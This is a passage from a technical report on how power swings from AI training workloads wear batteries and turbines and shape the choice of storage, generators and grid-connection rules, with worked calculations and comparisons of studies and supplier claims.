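| UPS battery, five minutes at 1,000 MW | 83 MWh | 13,140 | 0.17% |
| UPS battery, five minutes at 250 MW | 21 MWh | 52,560 | 0.67% |

The speed of the swings does not appear in the formula because swings twice as fast would produce twice as many discharges, each half the size. The size of the swings relative to the battery does matter, and a UPS battery is small because its buyers expect it to sit idle until the power fails.

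### What xAI did at Colossus

The best-known site battery for this purpose is at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. xAI built the data center in 122 days and started it in July 2024 with 100,000 GPUs, according to BigDATAwire (2025). xAI could move that fast because gas turbines on the site supplied power before the grid connection was in place.

Matching the turbines to the GPUs proved harder than expected. Holbrook and colleagues write that swings in demand like the site's, 10 to 20 MW several times a second, shorten the life of turbine shafts. They say the problem led xAI to install the first phase of 150 MW of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. By May 2025 the site was also drawing 150 MW from the grid.

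The anonymous source who told Malik about cracked turbines at the site also said the batteries were there to smooth the swings in power demand and reduce the strain on the turbines.

| Detail | Who reported it | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Jitters of 10 to 20 MW | Holbrook and colleagues | No, but they do not say who measured them |
| Jitter shortened shaft life | Holbrook and colleagues | No, but they cite no inspection |
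| Turbines cracked | One person, to Malik | Yes |
| Batteries added to protect the turbines | The same person, and separately Holbrook and colleagues | Partly |
| 150 MW of Megapacks | BigDATAwire, Holbrook and colleagues | No |

Publicly, the batteries were given a different purpose, which BigDATAwire described as backup for outages and periods of high electricity demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues add that xAI got grid power unusually early because it had joined a demand-response program, in which a customer draws less power when the utility asks. A battery lets the customer reduce its draw from the grid without stopping its GPUs.

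The size of the system is consistent with these additional uses. If the jitter was a 20 MW swing three times a second, a battery would need only 10 MW in each direction and about half a kilowatt-hour per half-cycle. The Megapacks are rated at 150 MW, fifteen times that power. Their rating matches the grid supply, which makes sense for backup. It would also suit a battery placed between the generators and the computers. Next Big Future, a technology newsletter, quotes an account that xAI used generators to charge the Megapacks, "which then discharge to power the training jobs."

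The rapid power swings would cause little battery wear. Tesla has presented the Megapack as a two-hour battery, so a 150 MW installation would store 300 MWh. Smoothing a continuous 20 MW swing would put about 146 full cycles a year on a battery of that size.

Speed is a harder requirement at Colossus because each half of a cycle lasts only about 170 milliseconds. Tesla says its batteries can manage changes in load over milliseconds, seconds or minutes. Suitably controlled batteries can handle changes within milliseconds. In the laboratory test by Shah's team, a battery kept a generator's output almost flat through 30-millisecond ramps. Neither xAI nor Tesla appears to have published measurements from Colossus before and after the installation, so it is unknown how well the Megapacks protected the turbines.

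xAI evidently found batteries useful, since S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) lists systems at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. But Elon Musk leads both xAI and Tesla, so the repeat order says less about the product than a purchase by an unrelated company would.

### Can smoothing wear out a battery in weeks?

Malik reports that some batteries used to smooth power demand lasted only weeks or months, though they should last a decade. The cycle counts above make this plausible for small batteries.

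Lead-acid UPS batteries typically survive a few hundred full cycles, and lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual choice for large systems, survive several thousand. Shallow cycles cause less wear, so a battery used to smooth power demand should last for the equivalent of more full cycles than that. Aging forecasts by Jensen and colleagues show roughly how many more. Their 60-year forecast assumes an average current that would fill the battery in 20 hours, and their ten-year forecast assumes one that would fill it in roughly four hours. If those averages cover both charging and discharging, the forecasts imply totals of about 13,000 and 11,000 full cycles, respectively.

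This table applies three cycle lives to the campus with the 500 MW swing:

| Assumed life | 500 MWh battery | 83 MWh UPS battery | 21 MWh UPS battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 full cycles | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 3.5 days |
| 5,000 full cycles | 2.3 years | 20 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 12,000 full cycles | 5.5 years | 11 months | 12 weeks |

Even with the generous allowance for shallow cycles, the smallest battery lasts only about three months, so it could need replacing within weeks without having a manufacturing defect. The large lithium battery lasts for years on the same duty, so a failure within weeks would suggest heat, a fault or bad controls.

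The example is severe because it assumes a swing of half the site's load all day, all year. At Dominion's 100 MW site, the swings were 10% to 15% of the rating. If the campus swung by 50 MW instead of 500 MW, every lifetime in the table would be ten times longer, and the smallest battery would last about a year at 5,000 cycles.

A UPS battery may also absorb little of the swing in demand. In a typical UPS, the converter that takes power from the supply follows the computers' demand, and the battery discharges only when the converter reaches a limit. That can happen in normal operation, because GPUs overshoot their rated power after a lull (Uptime Institute, 2025), and in a large cluster many of them do so almost simultaneously. Some operators may have set the converter to respond slowly so that the battery would smooth the demand. The failures reported to Malik would fit either case, because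 nobody has said how the owners used the batteries.

Heat could shorten the batteries' lives further. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which models AI sites powered by solar panels and batteries, estimates that a battery needs 2.3 kilowatt-hours of heat per MWh of capacity to warm by one degree Celsius. If the cells turned 3% of the power passing through them into heat, then at 250 MW and without cooling, the 500 MWh battery would warm by 6.5 degrees an hour and the 21 MWh battery by 2.6 degrees a minute. The smaller battery's real losses would probably be higher, because 250 MW would fill or drain it in about five minutes.

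*UPS Battery Failures* (2024), a maintenance bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes both problems in ordinary UPS batteries. Charging and discharging too often degrades the battery contacts and reduces capacity, and a battery can overheat if its owner installs a larger UPS without upgrading the air conditioning. The bulletin isn't about AI, but it suggests that early failure is a known consequence of misuse.

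The solar study found little battery degradation. Its batteries mainly power the site through the night, with extra capacity for bad weather, so they must store a lot of energy, and batteries that large also supply ample power. They cycle closer to once a day than to 144 times a day, the rate for the smallest battery in the example.

### What the suppliers say about battery life

Battery suppliers disagree about which chemistry can handle AI's volatile power demand, and they generally favor the one they sell. In Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *AI-Tolerant UPSs*, Schneider Electric says that lead-acid batteries struggle with rapid load changes, especially above 110% load, while lithium-ion batteries handle them "seamlessly". Data Centre Solutions' *AI data centers need immediate power nickel zinc delivers*, which promotes nickel-zinc batteries, also says that lead-acid struggles. But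 it says that repeated surges wear out lithium-ion batteries faster too and can make them overheat dangerously, which forces operators to buy extra capacity to spread the strain.

The point about extra capacity is consistent with the arithmetic, because a battery four times as large goes through a quarter as many full cycles under the same load. The case for nickel-zinc is harder to judge without cycle tests under a training load.

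No supplier appears to have answered Malik's report with failure rates or replacement records. Warranty terms for smoothing AI loads do not appear to be public either, though they would be more informative than any of these claims. Warranties for large batteries commonly limit the number of cycles or the energy discharged each year. If the warranty allowed one full cycle a day, the 500 MWh battery in the example would use six years' worth of cycles in one year. The buyer would therefore need a warranty written for this use, and a supplier confident in its cells should be willing to offer one.

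Independent research doesn't fill the gap yet. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang et al., 2026), a review of storage for these sites, lists degradation modeling among the main unsolved problems.

### Supercapacitors and flywheels

A lithium-ion battery stores energy through chemical reactions that gradually change its materials. A supercapacitor holds electric charge on the surface of its electrodes, so it can charge and discharge quickly and very often. But it stores little energy, and a typical design for this purpose runs out after seconds at full power.

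That is enough for training steps. Supercapacitors that could deliver 250 MW for 12 seconds would store 0.83 MWh, six times what the four-second swing requires. They would go through about 1.3 million full cycles a year, while manufacturers commonly rate them for around a million in total. Partial cycles cause less wear, though, and voltage and heat often affect aging more than the number of cycles does.

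Investors expect data centers to buy supercapacitors. In October 2026, Siemens led an investment in the supercapacitor maker Skeleton Technologies and obtained exclusive rights to sell Skeleton's products to data centers, according to movetheneedle.news' *AI data centres turn to supercapacitors to manage power swings* (2026).

A flywheel stores energy in a spinning rotor:

energy = ½ × I × ω²

Here I is the rotor's moment of inertia, which grows with its mass and width, and ω is its speed of rotation. Because energy depends on the square of the speed, a flywheel that slows to half speed releases three-quarters of its energy. Power electronics keep the output voltage and frequency constant over this range of speeds. By slowing to half speed, flywheels storing about 670 megajoules could supply the 500 megajoules required in each half-cycle of the example.

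A rotor that turns in step with the grid, as in a synchronous condenser, can't slow down nearly as far without disturbing the grid's frequency. If its speed may fall by 1%, it releases only 2% of its energy, so it would have to store about 25,000 megajoules to do the same job.

Flywheels have no cells to degrade, but their bearings wear and the stress in the rotor changes with every change of speed. Data centers have long used them to bridge the seconds until diesel generators start. Holbrook and colleagues write that batteries now compete with flywheels and synchronous condensers at sites with their own power plants, but give no performance figures for flywheels. No measurements of flywheels smoothing a large AI training load appear to be public.

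| Technology | Speed | Life under constant swings | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery storage system | Milliseconds to a quarter of a second, depending on controls | Years if large, weeks to months if small | At work at large AI sites |
| Supercapacitors | About 15 milliseconds in simulation | Far more cycles than a battery | Small next to planned projects |
| Flywheels with power electronics | Depends on the electronics | Not limited by chemistry; bearings and rotor wear | Established for short outages, unproven for AI swings |
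| Battery with supercapacitors | Supercapacitors cover the fast part | Fewer fast cycles for the battery | Tested in simulation |

Batteries with fast electronics can respond more quickly than published classifications may suggest. Mohammadi and colleagues assign large battery systems to changes over minutes and hours, and racks and UPS systems to anything faster. These categories describe how operators usually use each kind of storage.

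### A hybrid system in simulation

The hybrid approach uses supercapacitors for the fast part of each swing and batteries for the slow part. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated it at seven 50 MW data centers on a model of the grid in the northeastern United States. Each site had a 30 MW battery and 15 MW of supercapacitors that store 0.05 MWh, enough for 12 seconds at full power. The largest deviations from average demand were 16.5 to 18.5 MW across the sites, so the storage had more power than it needed.

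The two devices differ mainly in how quickly they follow a command. You and colleagues give the battery a time constant of 0.25 seconds and the supercapacitors 0.015 seconds. If a device with time constant τ simply tries to cancel a swing at frequency f, the fraction it leaves behind is

2πfτ / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

For one swing every four seconds, the battery would leave 37% of the swing and the supercapacitors 2%. At three swings a second, the rate of the jitter at Colossus, the battery would leave 98% and the supercapacitors 27%. A battery that slow would have done almost nothing to smooth the Colossus jitter, so xAI's Megapacks either respond much faster or don't rely on following commands in this way.

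The simulation produced the same pattern. Batteries alone smoothed the slow changes but left large spikes whenever the computing work changed phase. Adding supercapacitors greatly reduced those spikes, using a fixed rule that assigned the fast part of each swing to the supercapacitors and the rest to the batteries. A neural network then adjusted the commands using a forecast of demand over the next 0.64 seconds. A safeguard discarded about half of the network's corrections because they would have made the next moment worse than under the fixed rule.

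The predictive controller reduced the typical remaining fluctuation from 1.36 MW to 0.32 MW and the largest range from 11.5 MW to 5.1 MW. It also kept the supercapacitors near their starting charge, whereas the fixed rule slowly drained them. On the grid, the frequency of the worst-affected generator varied by 15.1 millihertz without storage and 1.3 millihertz with the full system. In a more detailed model of the generators, the worst variation fell from 15.8 to 2.9 millihertz.

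These results are strong evidence for the hybrid hardware but weaker evidence for the controller. The frequency tests compare the full system with no storage, so they don't show how much of the benefit the fixed rule alone would have delivered. You et al. also gave the controller a perfect forecast, whereas an operator might be able to predict the next training step but not a crash.

The simulation also can't show whether storage would have protected the turbines at Colossus, because models of this kind treat each generator's rotor as one rigid mass and so leave out the twisting that causes torsional fatigue. Nor did You and colleagues estimate how long the batteries would last.

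### How much storage developers install

Current practice is to install more battery power than smoothing alone would require. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site gas power, said in July 2026 that battery power averages 50% of gas capacity across its data center customers, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At that ratio, a site with 1 GW of gas generation would have about 500 MW of batteries, twice what is needed to smooth the 500 MW swing.

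One plausible reason is that several problems can occur at once. If a 200 MW turbine trips while the battery is discharging 250 MW to cover a peak, the battery has to supply 450 MW.

Liberty's figure gives power but not energy, so it doesn't show how long the batteries could run or how fast they would wear. For a 500 MW battery that stores 500 MWh, smoothing the four-second swing would use half the power rating, and even a crashed job would fill less than 3% of the energy capacity. Developers can use the rest for other purposes, which S&P Global says include replacing diesel backup generators and running on-site gas plants more efficiently.

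These uses compete for the same battery capacity. Backup works best with a full battery, while smoothing needs spare capacity to absorb surplus power when demand drops. The batteries in the solar study were full for more than a quarter of typical hours and could not have absorbed any surplus then. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a similar conflict with demand response, because energy used to help the grid is no longer available for an outage. An operator can reserve part of the capacity for each job, but then has to buy a larger battery.

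Fuel cells need proportionally more supercapacitor capacity. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Bloom Energy uses about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. The figure comes from "channel checks", an analyst's term for asking suppliers and customers, so the sources are anonymous, and Bloom does not confirm it in the report. Holbrook and colleagues used this ratio to estimate 1.6 GW for Project Jupiter.

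Here too, the power ratio does not account for energy. With 12 seconds of storage, as in the hybrid simulation, 1.6 GW of supercapacitors would hold 5.3 MWh. If demand jumped by 1.6 GW and the fuel cells took a minute to ramp steadily to meet it, they would fall 13 MWh short. Jupiter's designers would then need supercapacitors that store more than twice as much energy, batteries alongside them, or GPUs that change their demand more gradually.

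## Redesigning on-site power plants

A battery can absorb most of a power swing, but an islanded site must also do jobs the grid normally does. It has to hold its frequency near 60 Hz, match output to demand at every moment, and deliver enough current to trip a breaker when a cable short-circuits. Generators differ a lot in how well they do these jobs, so power swings affect which generators a developer should buy as well as how many.

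### Inertia, control and short circuits

When demand suddenly falls, the engine or turbine keeps pushing for a moment. The surplus energy speeds up the rotors, which raises the frequency. Heavy rotors speed up more slowly. Engineers measure this inertia by H, the number of seconds for which a spinning rotor could supply its generator's full rated output from stored energy alone. Just after a sudden change in demand, the frequency moves at

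rate = 60 Hz × (change in demand) / (2 × H × total generator rating)

Suppose a 1,000 MW campus runs on 1,600 MW of generators with an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds, and demand drops by 500 MW. The frequency starts rising at 3.1 Hz a second and passes 60.6 Hz after about 0.2 seconds unless something responds. The same drop would barely change the frequency of a large grid, because many more machines would share it.

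After a swing in load, each generator's governor, the device that adjusts its fuel, has to bring the frequency back. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids*, calculated how large a swing a generator can handle. They simulated eight versions of an islanded diesel generator of about 2.5 MW, with different inertia and governor settings. The frequency had to stay between 59.4 and 60.6 Hz and change by no more than 1 Hz per second. Starting from a load of 1 MW, the generator could take a single jump of 192 to 381 kW, depending on the version.

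A pause followed by a restart was harder for the generator to handle. The governor cuts fuel when the load drops, and if the load returns before the governor has finished adjusting, the generator is short of fuel when it needs more. This reduced the safe swing to between 135 and 282 kilowatts. Changes had to be 1.6 to 2.1 seconds apart to count as separate events, whereas Ko and Zhu's training steps last 2 seconds at most. The average dip in their data, 30%, would be 300 kilowatts here, more than any of the eight versions could handle. A real job also repeats the cycle for weeks, which a limit based on two changes doesn't cover.

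Governor settings mattered at least as much as rotor inertia. Raising the inertia by half increased the safe pause-and-restart swing from 196 to 216 kilowatts, while strengthening the governor's initial response raised it to 248. Retuning a governor also costs far less than replacing a generator. But the results come from simulations of one diesel machine, and the contractor M.C. Dean sponsored the work and employs two of its authors.

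A site that runs only on inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, may fail to isolate its own short circuits. Breakers usually detect a short circuit by its very high current. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through inverters, which limit the current to roughly 1.2 to 2 times the rating. Healthy equipment can briefly draw that much when it starts, so an ordinary breaker may not be able to distinguish a short circuit from a normal startup.

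### Why low-emission turbines need a steady load

Modern gas turbines limit nitrogen oxide emissions by mixing the fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which keeps the flame relatively cool. At low load, the mixture contains too little fuel to burn steadily. The controls then add a richer pilot flame or stop premixing, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel rise sharply. Upgrades can lower the load below which this happens from roughly half of rated load to about 35%, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

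Running spare turbines makes it easier to fall below this threshold. If sixteen turbines share a load that ten could carry, as in the earlier example of a site aiming for five nines, each runs at 62.5% of its rating when the site is at full power. If the load halves, each falls to 31%, below even the upgraded threshold. The operator could shut some of them down, but restarting them would take minutes.

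The amount of extra pollution depends on how long the load stays low. During a half-second pause, the rotors absorb part of the imbalance, and only a fraction of the dip may reach the flame. A crashed job or a long checkpoint gives the fuel controls time to reduce fuel flow to match the lower load.

Federal emission standards allow for some variation in turbine load. The Environmental Protection Agency updated them in January in its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), the hourly limits are based on a turbine running above 70% of its base load, and separate standards apply at part load. A dip below 70% is therefore not a violation in itself.

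The annual cap in a plant's own permit is a bigger risk. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would produce about 241 tons a year, just below the 250-ton line for a full federal review. If its hourly emissions doubled whenever the turbines fell below their load threshold, about 13 days of such running would use up the remaining 9 tons. Developers can avoid this by telling the regulator about low-load running in advance, but they may then have to accept a smaller plant or a longer review. The risk is still theoretical, since none of the permit disputes that Holbrook and colleagues describe was about fluctuating load.

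### Five kinds of generator

The comparison below draws mainly on Holbrook and colleagues and on approximate figures from *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026). The figures for linear generators come from Mainspring.

| Generator | Unit size | Response | Weak points under power swings | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
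| Large gas turbine | About 400 MW | Minutes | Shaft fatigue, emissions at low load, large loss if one trips | Four to seven years |
| Aeroderivative turbine (adapted jet engine) | 30–115 MW | Ramps up in 5–8 minutes | Shaft fatigue, emissions at low load | 18–24 months for small models |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | Starts in 30 seconds to 5 minutes, then ramps by over 100% a minute | Crankshaft fatigue | Varies by maker |
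| Fuel cell | Small modules in large banks | Slow without supercapacitors | Little short-circuit current | Faster than combustion plants, according to one buyer |
| Linear generator | 0.25 MW, in 3 MW blocks | 0–100% output, time not published | Little short-circuit current, no published wear data | A year or less |

Estimates of turbine delivery times differ. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* gives four to seven years across turbine models, and Holbrook and colleagues say the first open slots are now after 2030. Ghosh and colleagues' shorter estimate applies to turbines of about 30 to 40 MW, which arrive from the factory largely assembled.

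Small turbines ramp by 10% to 15% of their load a minute, according to Ghosh and colleagues, so they would need at least two minutes to follow a one-third drop in demand. A piston engine would need less than 20 seconds. These are ordinary loading rates, and governors react faster in an emergency. A training step lasts only a second or two, so even an engine can't comfortably follow every one. The engine's advantage is greatest when a job starts, stops or crashes.

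Navarro, a representative of the engine maker Generac, told Data Center Frontier in *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy* that diesel is still the preferred fuel for backup power, partly because diesel generators respond to load faster than gas ones. The limits that Yang and colleagues found for a diesel generator may therefore be too loose for the gas engines that most islanded sites use.

A power plant made up of many small units loses little capacity when one fails. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. The failure of one engine would remove less than 0.2% of the site's generating capacity, but a swing in its demand would still affect every engine at once.

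Maintenance schedules may also need to change, because engine makers usually base them on operating hours. Caterpillar's example schedule, which Holbrook and colleagues cite, has a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours and a major one after 80,000. At one training step a second, an engine would go through 72 million load cycles before the first overhaul. Holbrook and colleagues note that the right interval depends on how the owner uses the engine, but counting hours would not distinguish this fluctuating load from a steady one.

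Fuel cells generate electricity without combustion or a rotating shaft. They still need supercapacitors to cover sudden changes in demand, and nobody has yet run them at gigawatt scale, but large orders continue. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW* that American Electric Power (AEP) expects to spend about $4 billion on a 702 MW Bloom Energy plant in Wyoming for Google.

### How a linear generator works

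At the center of Mainspring's machine is a cylinder with two sliding assemblies, called oscillators, that face each other and carry magnets. Behind each oscillator is a sealed pocket of air that acts as a spring. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The air springs push the oscillators together and compress a mixture of fuel and air.
2. The mixture gets hot enough to react throughout, without a flame, and the pressure drives the oscillators apart.
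3. The magnets move through copper coils and generate electricity. The air springs store some of the energy for the next compression.
4. Fresh fuel and air replace the exhaust.

The reaction stays below about 1,500°C, the temperature at which nitrogen oxides begin to form in large amounts. The oscillators move on cushions of air, so the machine needs no oil. Electronics convert the output to direct current, which an inverter then converts to alternating current.

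A linear generator has no shaft or crank for swings in demand to break, but it also lacks the heavy rotor that would give an islanded site inertia. Because its power passes through an inverter, it probably can't deliver much more short-circuit current than a battery can. Miller's suggestion that linear generators can run alongside large turbines also makes sense because the turbines would supply the missing inertia and short-circuit current.

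### What Mainspring claims and what it has measured

The most detailed public test of Mainspring's linear generator is a state-funded trial at a grocery store in Colton, California. *High-efficiency and Ultra-low Emissions Linear Generator Demonstration Project in Southern California* (Simpson and Davidson, 2024), written by Mainspring's own staff and a consultant, reports on nine months of running a 230-kilowatt pilot unit. The company's current claims are on its website and in its datasheet, *Mainspring Linear Generator*.

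| Property | Current claim | Measured in Colton |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 46% | Slightly above 41% |
| Nitrogen oxides | Below 1.5 parts per million | 1.6 in a third-party test, against a limit of 2.5 |
| Output range | 0–100% | Followed the store's load between about 130 and 230 kilowatts |
| Response to sudden load | "Near-instant" | Not measured |

The emissions result is strong, and the current model may well have closed the small efficiency gap. The trial can't support the claim about speed, because Mainspring averaged its data over 15-minute intervals. The store also stayed connected to the grid, which covered any brief mismatch between supply and demand.

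Mainspring Energy tells utilities that its generators balance variable load well enough to eliminate the need for battery storage, but its datasheet doesn't specify how quickly they respond to a sudden change in load. The datasheet lists an output range from zero to full power, which is useful but doesn't show how a generator would respond if a training job stopped in 50 milliseconds. The company's website also cites 1.5 million operating hours, equal to about 170 generator cores running for a year. Those hours are evidence of durability, though not necessarily under an AI load.

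Mainspring's first AI data center may already offer a better test. In spring 2025, Miller told Latitude Media that the company was about to power the site, which would start disconnected from the grid, with no diesel backup, and grow in steps of 25 to 50 MW. She did not name the customer or the location. In 2026 the company said that its first full-scale deployment at a new data center had come online in summer 2025, and it named Rowan Digital Infrastructure, Vantage Data Centers and EdgeConneX among its customers. Frequency and voltage records from that first site would resolve much of the argument about speed, but none appear to be public.

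Factory output limits how much Mainspring can help the biggest campuses. S&P Global (2025) reported in August that the company was expanding its plant in Monterrey, Mexico, to 325 MW a year. Even without spares, a 1 GW campus would need 4,000 units, or about three years of that output. AEP's order for up to 1.6 GW would take about five years, which fits the schedule through 2034. A second factory, near Pittsburgh, depends largely on an $87 million federal grant. Miller's promise of delivery within months is therefore credible for a 50 MW site but not for a 1 GW campus.

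### Seven simulated sites

Ghosh and colleagues also tested combinations of equipment in a detailed electrical simulation, published in July 2026. They scaled up the power trace of one Nvidia GB200 machine training a language model to represent a 300 MW site. The simulated site's demand swung between about 200 and 300 MW.

The difference between two kinds of inverter control is central to the study. A grid-following inverter measures the existing voltage and feeds in current to match, so it needs another source to set the voltage and frequency. A grid-forming inverter sets both itself. In the table, each battery system includes solar panels, and each turbine is rated at about 40 MW.

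| Case | Supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turbines only | Frequency reached 61.5 Hz with eight turbines; ten improved it. Not recommended |
| 2 | Nine turbines, 50 MW of grid-following batteries | Large frequency swings remained. Not recommended |
| 3 | Four turbines, 200 MW of grid-forming batteries | Batteries followed the load while turbines adjusted slowly. Recommended |
| 4 | 350 MW of grid-forming batteries only | Frequency stayed between 59.9 and 60.25 Hz |
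| 5 | 300 MW of grid-forming and 50 MW of grid-following batteries | Grid-forming part took the swings. Recommended |
| 6 | Grid fails; 300 MW of grid-forming batteries and two turbines take over | Brief voltage dips of about 3%. Recommended |
| 7 | Site reconnects to the grid | An adaptive form of grid-forming control performed best |

In the first case, eight turbines had enough capacity to meet the peak but failed to hold the frequency. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that turbines alone are unsuitable for AI loads unless software or GPU controls smooth the demand first. Adding two turbines helped, but they would cost more, and an air-quality regulator could be hard to persuade to approve them. Repeated changes in torque would also shorten the turbines' lives.

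That conclusion is convincing for a load this volatile, but the simulated swing was a third of peak demand, while the swings at Dominion's 100 MW site were 10% to 15% of its rating. Scaling up from a single machine also assumes that every GPU on the site changes its power draw at the same time. A site with well-smoothed demand might be able to run on turbines alone.

The case for grid-forming control is less clear than the table suggests. Between the second and third cases, Ghosh and colleagues changed the type of control, quadrupled the size of the battery system, and removed five turbines. The third combination works, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the control method.

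The all-battery cases don't test whether the solar panels could keep the batteries charged, because the model treats the batteries as a source that never runs down. None of the cases includes a short circuit on the site, which Holbrook and colleagues expect an inverter-only island to handle poorly.

In the sixth case, the turbines join 1.5 seconds into the simulation, which is optimistic because the paper gives their start-up time as about 10 minutes. If the turbines started cold, the batteries would need to supply 50 megawatt-hours to carry the 300 MW load for those 10 minutes. The load was also flat, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if the grid failed during a large swing in demand.

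A small data center in Sparks, Nevada, already runs mostly on inverters. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials operate it on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which would mean about 40 hours of downtime. The site keeps a grid connection as backup, so it only partly tests off-grid operation.

### Condensers, inverters and spare units

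A synchronous condenser can supply the inertia and short-circuit current that inverters lack. It is essentially a generator with no engine, and it draws a little electricity to keep spinning. In the earlier example, adding 500 MW of condensers with the same H would slow the initial rise in frequency from 3.1 to 2.4 Hz a second. Some condensers have a flywheel, which slows the rise further.

Synchronous condensers do not reduce the swings in a data center's power demand. According to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), they stiffen the grid while "the data center load profile is unchanged." They give a battery or governor time to act. If a developer bought only condensers, the generators would still have to follow the load swings of every training step.

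Grid-forming batteries respond to swings in AI power demand. According to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), they act as independent voltage sources and can imitate the effect of inertia. However, they supply limited short-circuit current, so Holbrook and colleagues argue that an off-grid site without engines or turbines also needs synchronous condensers. At a gas-powered site, the generators can supply this current and the batteries can absorb the swings in demand.

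Generator makers have begun to sell this combination. Generac is working with the inverter company EPC Power to supply batteries and grid-forming inverters to data centers, as RER reported in *Generac and EPC Power to Deploy Energy Solutions for Data Center Market*. In *Meeting the Many-Gigawatt Challenge*, Generac's Shaikh told Microgrid Knowledge that AI training has "very variable load profiles" and that batteries could help. His colleague Brad Witter made the same case for batteries and grid-forming inverters in November, in Larson's *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power* (2026). Generac profits from selling the batteries, but it has little reason to exaggerate the limits of its own generators.

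Spare generators also help by adding inertia and short-circuit current and by reducing each machine's share of a load swing. But extra turbines lower the load on each unit, bringing it closer to the level below which emissions rise. Batteries don't have that drawback, which is a good reason to buy them before adding more turbines than reliability requires.

Connecting to the grid later may not end the problem. In *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025), Siemens Energy told the Texas grid operator that a generator can be exposed to two to three times as much of a data center's power fluctuation on a weak grid as on a strong one. The swings can grow by up to another 50% if they also match the frequency at which the generator naturally oscillates against the grid, typically 0.5 to 2 Hz. Training steps can repeat at frequencies in that range. Siemens Energy was presenting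 equipment to fix this, so it had an interest in emphasizing the worst case, but operators of a remote campus at the end of a long line should take the warning seriously.

### Why orders have moved to piston engines

Holbrook and colleagues track 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. They describe a drastic shift in those orders from turbines to piston engines. A year earlier they counted 12 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders, and by September there were 22. Caterpillar is raising its large-engine output to nearly three times the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

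In December, ERock agreed to supply generators for a 486 MW campus in Texas (Proctor, 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*). The company's units are half a megawatt each, according to Holbrook and colleagues, so the campus would need almost a thousand of them.

Holbrook and colleagues explain the shift to engines by the scarcity of turbines. Data center developers compete with utilities for turbines, while utilities have much less interest in engines. AEP alone said in July that it had secured about 13 GW of gas turbines through 2031, as Patel (2026) reported in *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*. Power swings are another plausible reason for the shift, because engines follow load faster than turbines do.

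Engines have other advantages unrelated to swings in power demand. A portable engine that stays on a site for less than 12 months can avoid the permits that apply to permanent sources. Federal rules don't extend this exemption to turbines of any useful size. Engines also don't need boilermakers, a scarce trade that large combined-cycle plants depend on.

Data center developers still want turbines despite the swings in AI power demand. One buyer paid 16% above the fixed price to take over someone else's delivery slot. Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines at an off-grid campus in Texas. In July, the equipment packager Dynamis announced an order for 76 small turbines, totaling about 1.3 GW, for data centers and oil and gas sites, according to Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order*.

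xAI's choices are the most telling. After adding batteries to steady its turbines at Colossus 1, it sought a permanent permit for 41 turbines at Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, and Mississippi approved the plant in March 2026. Swings seem to have changed what developers install beside their generators more than which generators they choose. No public figures divide the shift to engines between the two causes, but the turbine shortage probably explains most of it.

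## Conditions set by grid operators, and testing before connection

A data center on the grid can rely on the grid's power plants for inertia and short-circuit current, but its developer has to show grid operators that the site won't destabilize the system. In 2026 operators began asking for much more evidence of this. They are worried about power swings and sudden disconnection, in which a data center stops drawing from the grid and switches to its own backup supply.

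### Why data centers disconnect

A disconnection usually starts with a fault, a short circuit on the grid from a cause such as lightning or a fallen tree. Voltage dips over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the faulty line, often within a tenth of a second. A data center's UPS may then switch the computers to batteries. If the dip is deep or long, or several come in quick succession, diesel generators may take over. Those generators usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes once they start, and some sites have stayed off the grid for hours.

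When data centers switch to backup power, their computers keep working, so the owner may count this as a success, but the grid operator suddenly has too much generation. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW onto backup power after a single fault. PJM, which runs the grid there, called it the largest such event in its history, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Cheerla and Yogarathnam add that the breakers had cleared the fault correctly. The first sites to leave the grid caused voltages to rise, and the high voltage made more sites leave. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, gives a lower figure for the loss, roughly 3,000 MW.

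The data centers were reacting to voltage, so steadier computing would not have prevented this. The problem is also not specific to AI. Cryptocurrency mines were involved in 28 of the 32 events of 100 MW or more that Texas has had since January 2023.

### The Level 3 alert

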